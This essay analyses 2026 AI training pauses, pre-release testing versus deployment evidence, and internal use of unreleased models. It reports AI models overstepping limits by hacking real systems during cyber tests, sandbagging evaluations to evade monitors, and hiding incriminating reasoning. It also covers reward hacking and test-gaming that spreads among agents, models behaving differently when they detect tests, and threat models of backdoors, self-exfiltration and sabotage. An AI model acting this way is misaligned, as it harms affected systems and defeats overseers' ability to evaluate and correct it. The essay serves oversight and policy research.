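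Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This condition is better than a fixed date, but it leaves open what would satisfy the company, and the pressure to start training will be strong. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

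Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay leaves Anthropic's current models on sale. The delay and the company's pause on general releases of new frontier models together put Anthropic close to a small, voluntary version of the full halt in the table of four states, with existing products exempt. The company could lift either restriction first. Better misuse classifiers would allow more releases, and better security and alignment would allow the training run, so the order may depend on which work is finished first.

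### What a six-week delay does to the timeline

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters think is a slight underestimate. This estimate implies that Anthropic would lose only about 6% of the 42 days.

The important assumption is that research and development continue during the delay, which Anthropic has confirmed. In a footnote that TechCrunch quoted, Amodei says smaller-scale work will let the company make up some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. This is compatible with the 6% figure because the two claims concern different dates. Amodei is talking about a particular model's schedule, while the forecasters are estimating when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, which also depends on better algorithms and later models. The next model could easily arrive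 a month late while AI reaches the dangerous level three days late.

The forecasters also expect AI to do more and more of the research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discussed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Postponing one pretraining run does not stop existing models from being used for that research. However, METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide for a forecast in days to be precise.

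For the same reason, Lifland's team expects more from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, provided the company keeps it up. The team would prefer to pause all AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If a training limit is meant to gain time, these figures strongly support applying it to experiments as well as the largest runs.

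But a delay can do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. If the new clusters prevent a theft of the next model's weights, the six weeks will have been worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without the delay. The estimate doesn't measure that benefit, so it doesn't show that the delay is useless.

### What came back first, and who could check

Both companies resumed activities in a similar order, starting with tests and other controlled uses of existing models, then most RL, and finally some of the riskiest training. Existing products stayed on sale throughout, as they would under the international plans. Only OpenAI's August halt delayed both the release of a finished model and the training of its successors, and the large training run resumed slightly before the release.

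The public learned about several of these halts too late to check anything.

| Halt | Company's account | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | August 18, after the pause had ended | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | August 18, during the hold | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI's September halt | At the time | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
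| Anthropic's April freeze on RL changes | August 31, months after it ended | A new certificate for each repaired environment |
| Anthropic's summer RL pause | August 31, after most RL had resumed | New monitoring, with manual review for some environments |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 30, during the delay | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |

In every case, the company decided whether it had met the condition. Outsiders sometimes couldn't tell that a halt was under way. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL for several weeks, so the pause was probably in progress when the Axios article appeared.

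A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about the pretraining delay, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders would have trouble telling it from a real delay, since the chips would be busy either way. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. This offers some protection, but only if an employee is willing to risk their career.

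Evaluators embedded in the company are a better answer, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. With roughly the access of employees, they should be able to find out whether a large pretraining run has started. They would have more trouble deciding whether one should start, because they can't measure "satisfied with safety progress".

Some of the other conditions would be much easier to audit. An evaluator could stage a fake security breach at OpenAI and time the response against the 30-minute targets, or count how many research workloads run in the new environments. At Anthropic, an evaluator could recheck 300 randomly chosen RL environments. If all 300 passed a reliable check, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the environments were faulty, compared with the more than 10% that Anthropic flagged in April.

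Lifland's team would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block training until safety improves. Inspectors could check compliance with a cap from records of what the chips were doing, without having to agree on whether a model was aligned. They could see how fast a company was moving, but they would still need tests like these to decide when it was safe to speed up.

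## What tests before release find and what public use finds

A company that releases a model is predicting how it will behave when millions of people use it. In 2026, researchers compared some of these predictions with what happened after release, and several accidents exposed behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. The last column refers only to releasing the model being studied, since developers can often use data from older products.

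| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Needs new training? | Needs release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities | Abilities that the model hides or testers fail to draw out | No | No |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards | Ways past the safeguards | Attacks the testers don't think of | No | No |
| Experiments on deliberately flawed models | How bad training causes bad behaviour, and whether audits catch it | How often ordinary training goes wrong | Yes, but not of a stronger model | No |
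| Restricted access | Failures during skilled professional work | What criminals and ordinary users do | No | To a few organisations |
| Monitoring of public use | Common failures and new kinds of misuse | Failures that nobody notices, and catastrophes until they happen | No | Yes |

Capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if it has some reason to hide it. Testers had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it hides abilities on its own initiative.

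Red-teaming has a similar limit, as the partial bypass reported within days of Fable 5's release showed.

### What the cyber-test incidents revealed

Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, and then got into a real company's database.

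Anthropic found three of these failures by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. Public use played no part in finding them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the scan found no other case as serious. The fourth incident dated from January, so the evidence had been in the company's files for months. Regulators could require a search like this during a full halt, because it involves no training or release.

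Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that should make it stop. To test for bias, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Adding more signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that they might be, but it mostly carried on.

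According to the assessment, audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and reliably finding the most concerning behaviour at that stage remains difficult. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that could not be solved within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. It has since built a simulated one. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

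The problem appeared in 82% of runs of the right test, so two runs would have had a 97% chance of exposing it. The old audits missed it because they lacked the right scenario, and running them more often would have helped very little. Ordinary customers might not have found it either, since Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. The 82% rate probably overstates how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. In all the harmful runs, the model also correctly treated some part of the situation as fake.

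Before launch, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it when to stop. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within normal variation and its scores were comparable to Mythos Preview's. Employees also found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the misalignment. An exit condition requiring a new model to score about as well as its predecessor would have allowed this release.

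Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

### A model trained on flawed tasks

Auditors rarely know whether a model that passes their tests is safe or has fooled them. The experiment with 80 hackable RL environments helps with this because its designers knew what had gone wrong in training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) call the resulting model Hacker-Opus and describe it as a plausible example of what Anthropic might have produced without its efforts to prevent reward hacking.

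The extra training on flawed tasks probably caused the behaviour. The model that the researchers started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in their simulations. Anthropic also ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack on eight of its production models, and none of them attacked Hugging Face. The model trained on the flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%.

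Yet Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when a test had no obvious grader or offered no reward for cheating. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary behavioural tests hardly reveal its misalignment. A company that had trained such a model by accident could therefore have approved it for release. The tests that exposed it resembled attacks that had already happened, so the researchers had a good idea of where to look.

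Mythos 5 was one of the eight production models that never attacked Hugging Face in the simulation, although it had already broken into real systems during a different exercise. A clean result in one scenario can therefore be poor evidence of how a model will behave in another that looks similar.

The experiment needed more RL but no model stronger than those Anthropic already had. A training limit with a narrow exemption for safety research would allow it, provided the company secured the weights it had deliberately made dangerous. This weakens the argument that safety researchers need Model B. They may still need to repeat the work on stronger models, because Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve.

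### How predictions compare with public use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has tried to predict failures by replaying real conversations. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for about 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the predicted and actual rates of bad behaviour. They studied four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations.

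The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right in 12 and the usual prompts were right in 7.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method's predictions were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change from the previous model, but they were no more accurate on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, so the method is mainly useful as a warning that something has shifted.

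The method's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If regulators had set a ceiling of 10 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed before release and failed afterwards. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

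Calculator hacking is also the best example of a new failure that replay could have caught. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated conversations found that replay would have revealed it before release. But this is only one behaviour, fairly common and mostly harmless, and a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

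OpenAI now uses replay in its safety reviews, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Replay depends on earlier products having been public, but the model under test can stay unreleased. A company with suitable conversations to replay could therefore use the method on B whether release or training comes first.

Older conversations are less useful. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents' work than for other failures. People rarely gave AI long tasks with tools when the WildChat conversations took place.

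New conversations with A would give B's testers more realistic material, which is a good reason to release A even if A's safety record proves little about B. The benefit is smaller if older products stay on sale, as they did during the 2026 halts, because those products also supply conversations. But people may use a more capable model for different things.

Internal use can also supply material for tests before release. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the tools and files. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator better information raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

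Monitoring of real use can also fail. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are harder to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Because the researchers asked the question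 directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. But frontier models have advanced since, and the trend suggests that today's would score higher.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% each of real and replayed conversations.

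Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what it does. *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on models that recognise tests, defines its title phrase as the difference between a model's behaviour when it recognises a test and in conditions like real use. Measurements of that difference disagree. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. That comparison can't establish a cause, because the most obviously artificial scenarios may also be the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect on outcomes.

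*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that add or remove the models' thoughts about being tested, and so come closer to isolating the cause. Schoen and colleagues found that this changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found that it had at most small effects on the answers of models with published weights.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In Anthropic's simulated cyber exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had described their environment as a simulation. A model might behave better in a test because it expects a grader to penalise harm, or worse because it concludes that no real person will suffer. So testers can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that real behaviour will always be worse than test behaviour.

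Astra shows how much a model's awareness of testing can weaken the evidence for releasing it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra early and found that it was more aware of being tested than its predecessor. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra was aligned.

Developers can at least check how artificial their tests look to a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate at which a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations with the rate in real use. A large gap suggests the tests are unrealistic, but a small gap is weaker evidence that they are realistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Regulators could still ask for both rates before accepting that a model has passed its safety tests.

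### Cheating among groups of agents

After release, large numbers of AI agents (models that act with little human direction) can work on one another's output. Some failures might appear only when they do, which would be a strong argument for releasing first. But *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that researchers can find at least one such failure in a laboratory.

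Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an agent could stop and report the fault instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

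An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread to 34% of the agents who then saw them. Vaid suggests two explanations: agents take acceptance as permission, and seeing a cheat shows them how to do it even when the reviewer has rejected it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating depended heavily on the task, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

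All the models in the study were already on the market, but a company could run the same experiments on a withheld model before anyone outside used it. Working in a laboratory also let Vaid change a single label and measure the effect, which would be very difficult in public traffic.

The results don't establish how often cheating begins in real teams, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. They also vary by model, so each new model would need its own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although by the 3/*n* rule its true cheating rate there could still be about 3.5%. Testing 256 copies of one model is a poor substitute for observing an economy in which agents from rival companies trade, so some group effects may appear only after release.

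### Which questions need release or a stronger model

Release remains the best way to learn about common failures and criminals' methods, and it is the only way to fully check predictions such as OpenAI's. Restricted access mainly shows how a model performs when experts use it, and it has its own risks when partners use models with fewer safeguards. Since the summer, Anthropic has asked partners who test such models to seal their test systems by default, confirm that each task has a solution and monitor every run.

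Those rules make tests safer, but a sealed exercise with a fair solution would not have revealed what Mythos 5 does when it has no permitted way to succeed. Developers also need to simulate broken and impossible tasks, which they can do for A today without releasing it.

Testers need a stronger model, B, to find out whether it has new dangerous abilities and whether methods for overseeing A still work on it. OpenAI's testers found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. But most such questions matter because somebody intends to build or use B, so while a training limit holds everywhere, regulators don't need to know whether B would evade its monitors.

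Companies can do a lot of useful work without releasing a model or training a stronger one. They can search old transcripts for missed incidents, replay existing traffic, study groups of agents, and retrain current models on flawed tasks to see what goes wrong. Much of this could happen during a full halt, before regulators decide whether to allow release or training first.

Regulators could also require independent auditors to pass one such exercise before either part of the halt is lifted. The auditors would receive several ordinary models and a deliberately flawed one like Hacker-Opus, without knowing which was flawed. If they couldn't identify it, regulators would have little reason to trust their clean report on A or B.

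## Internal use of models withheld from the public

The company's staff may be using Model B every day while auditors decide whether it is fit for release. A release freeze stops outsiders from sending requests to B, but B's output can still reach them. Customers run the code B writes for the company's products, and the training data B generates shapes the models they will use next year.

### How a withheld model affects the outside world

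Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Model 2, which the company uses internally but has not released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that researchers use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Claude models already write the vast majority of the code that Anthropic puts into production, according to 吕 (2026) in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*. An older Claude model also reviews code, and Mowshowitz infers from this in *Anthropic Risk Report* that people no longer do most of the reviewing. If so, a flaw that both models miss can reach production before a person has read the code.

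A release freeze does little about most of the ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight, and six of them need no outside users. The model could deliberately do safety research badly, either on all projects or on chosen ones. It could hide backdoors in code, corrupt its successors' training data, copy itself to machines elsewhere, or keep running on the company's own machines without permission. Only the other two, sabotaging rival developers and swaying government decisions, would be much easier with customers.

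Safeguards on internal use can also be looser. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting accidentally turned off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, affecting 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. 吕 puts the number of contractors at about 50,000 and adds that the same setting turned off logging, so normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. Anthropic later found no evidence of misuse. Still, a release freeze that allowed this kind of internal use would leave a large group of people with access.

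Anthropic monitors what its agents do. In August they made more than a billion decisions, and a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), which works out to roughly 21,000 blocked actions. A separate system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week. People read only about 50 of them, so the review depends almost entirely on how well software ranks the rest. Mowshowitz notes that the filter between the two stages cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of the cases Anthropic tested, the filter also discarded most of the real problems.

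### Twelve months of progress in a six-month hold

Suppose regulators keep B from the public for six months after it is finished, and research inside the company runs twice as fast as it did before AI began to help. When the public gets B, the company will be twelve months of progress ahead of it, measured at the old pace, instead of six.

The example assumes that staff may use AI for capabilities research from the first day of the hold, that they have enough chips to test their ideas, and that no training limit stops them from using the results. It also assumes a constant pace, but the pace could rise during the six months if B helps to build a better model and staff switch to it, or fall if good ideas become harder to find. The hold contains about eight months of progress at 1.3 times the old pace, and eighteen months at three times.

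Model B accounts for only part of this speed-up, since the company would still have Model A. Suppose, for illustration, that A alone brings research to 1.8 times the old pace and B raises that to 2 times. Banning internal use of B for six months would then reduce progress over that period from 12 months' worth at the old pace to 10.8. Banning A as well would remove another 4.8 months' worth. A rule that covers only the newest model may therefore leave most of the speed-up in place.

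Release-first doesn't remove the problem either, because staff can still use A to invent better training methods. These methods add to the overhang that builds up until the training limit ends. But untested methods are less dangerous than a finished model, and some will fail when the company tries them at full scale.

### How fast research is going

The doubling in the example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, together doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes.

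Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. METR settled on about 2 and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

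METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, so AI would account for 4.8 of the six extra months in the example. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025, and scores on well-specified benchmark tasks may not reflect progress on messier work.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing any of this from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone fit a different pattern, steady progress with one jump at Mythos. Adding recent internal releases raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. During a long release freeze, the public would have no new models to judge from.

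If overall progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up far more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that capability grows through both more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If computing power normally contributes a third, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

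Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output therefore requires four to nine times the labour. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

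That agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that the results revealed little about overall risk. People find it hard to judge how much slower they would have been without a tool they use all day.

Anthropic has also measured how much of its research AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three figures that could let the public follow AI development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reports that by August, Claude led about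 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

If AI did its 26% share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. Most of any doubling in speed would have to come from the much larger share that people and Claude do together. Claude also rated its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness, although a consistent bias would affect the estimated change since February less than the estimated level.

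OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers had chosen which tasks to hand over, so the rate for all research is probably lower. A failed attempt also takes up someone's time, because a person has to notice that it failed.

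Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

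These findings can all be right, because the companies use AI differently and measured different things. Google's experience shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without getting better models any sooner, so regulators shouldn't treat the share of AI-written code as a measure of research speed. They should plan for a doubling at a company like Anthropic, but be ready for the true figure to be much smaller or larger.

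### The two internal-only models

Anthropic's August report covered two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the company didn't expect to use it widely anywhere. Model 2 was somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, and staff used it heavily. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

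Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 varied by test. On AECI it led by about 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz converts to roughly a month of progress, though the margin of error was wide. On CoBench, a set of 449 problems from Anthropic's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. With that many problems, Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is probably not due to chance, but Mythos Preview's lead over Mythos 5 could be. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

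A model can therefore be slightly ahead on a general index but far ahead at AI research, the skill that matters most for building a successor. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, or that it may have thought the model too capable or too dangerous to release. Whatever the reason, Model 2 is the closest real example of a training-first process that never reaches the second step, release.

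Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before staff began using it widely, and first tried it in parts of the company with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people and specialists, and relied largely on tests of earlier versions. Mowshowitz thinks internal use may need the stricter review, since it could be the greater danger. That seems right for a model used mainly for research. Customers can complain about a public model's bad answers, but a subtle error in a training dataset may go unnoticed until the next model is finished.

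The company also admitted it was less confident than before that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the early warning threshold in its safety policy. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version described it as plausible that the company had passed that threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

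METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A rule that takes effect at exactly 2 is hard to apply when the evidence is consistent with anything from 1.3 to 3. Regulators who want to limit internal use would do better to start at a lower figure and tighten the limits gradually.

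### The dispute over internal use

Once a company has trained B, refusing to use it doesn't make its weights any harder to steal. The argument for internal use is that the company may as well let B look for holes in the company's security and help researchers test monitors and find faults in training data. Staff who work with a model for weeks also notice things that tests miss. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much of Anthropic's safety case, still considers pilot use inside a company valuable if someone monitors it properly. Under the training-first order, regulators deciding whether to release B would have little evidence besides tests and this experience.

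*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues, is the best-known warning about internal use. It describes two risks. The first is that AI systems could automate research so quickly that staff lose track of what the systems are doing, and a misaligned model could use the opportunity to gather resources and influence. The second is that the model could obey its owner and make that owner too powerful. A company that wanted ten times as many researchers used to have to hire them, which governments and competitors would notice. It can now run more copies of a model without anyone outside knowing.

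Stix and colleagues want companies to set rules on who may use an internal model and for what, with a dedicated board to oversee them. They also want companies to share information about these models with governments and prepare for emergencies together. Later work has focused on making this enforceable. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that a one-time assessment does not suit internal systems well, because companies keep changing them after the assessment.

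Events since 2025 have addressed some of Apollo's worries. The public knows about Model 2, and METR got more access to Anthropic than any outsider could have expected a year earlier. But Anthropic set the terms of that access, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

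Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, because publishing ways to speed up research during a slowdown would defeat the slowdown's purpose. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the full version from a regulator bound to secrecy. Not every outside check has depended on redactions, either. For an earlier assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's written report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The trust that helps govern Anthropic also had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

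Releasing a model doesn't fully resolve the concern about concentrated power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. Even if this estimate is well off, a company with a hundred thousand chips can use its public model for research that its customers can't do.

### What current law requires

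California's SB 53 covers internal use most directly. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must consider catastrophic risk before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule. At double speed, six months of progress could happen in those three months. The law does not let officials forbid internal use, and a developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it offers that model to outsiders.

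New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and also covers risk from internal use. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline is an improvement if the incident involves a model that is still running.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to apply. Most of its duties begin when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Putting a system into service can include a company's own use, but the Act exempts research and development that takes place before then. Its recitals also exclude purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo sets out several readings under which the Act would still cover internal deployment, along with the exceptions a company could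 invoke. A model that researchers in California use only to improve other models would be a difficult case.

Under all these laws, releasing A brings more outside scrutiny than using B internally. Lifting a halt training-first would therefore leave B, the stronger model, under the weaker rules unless governments added new ones.

### Rules that could limit internal use

Companies can choose to withhold a model from their own staff. OpenAI did this for some work on Astra in August, and Anthropic disclosed in November that it had done something similar with one of its models. The table shows what different rules would do in the example of Models A and B before month 10.

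| Rule | Release-first order | Training-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before internal use | Little effect after regulators clear A for the public | Staff can't use B until someone approves it |
| Safety work only | Slows the build-up of new training methods | Staff can study B but not use it to design a successor |
| Outside evaluators with access to staff and data | Mainly useful for spotting secret preparations | Often the only outsiders who see B at all |
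| Maximum gap between internal and public models | Almost no effect while A is public | The company must stop using B, or regulators must release it |
| 14-day wait before capabilities research | No effect, since there is no new model | Covers the first half of month 9 |

Requiring approval before internal use does the most to make the training-first order safer, because internal use is the most dangerous step. Regulators could grant approval in stages, first allowing a small trial on isolated systems and then deciding about wider use, much as Anthropic did with Model 2. They should insist on tests of the final version, even if that delays the trial by a few weeks.

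Limiting B to safety work would keep the main benefit of training it first while removing much of the speed-up, but much research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, repairing a faulty RL environment makes the resulting model more honest and also better at its job. An evaluator could compare how much computing power goes to each. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of this kind halfway through METR's visit, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has published its own breakdown for one week in July. The company fairly points out that safety research often needs less computing power, so a small share doesn't prove a lack of effort. A rule based on named projects would probably work better than one based on shares of computing power.

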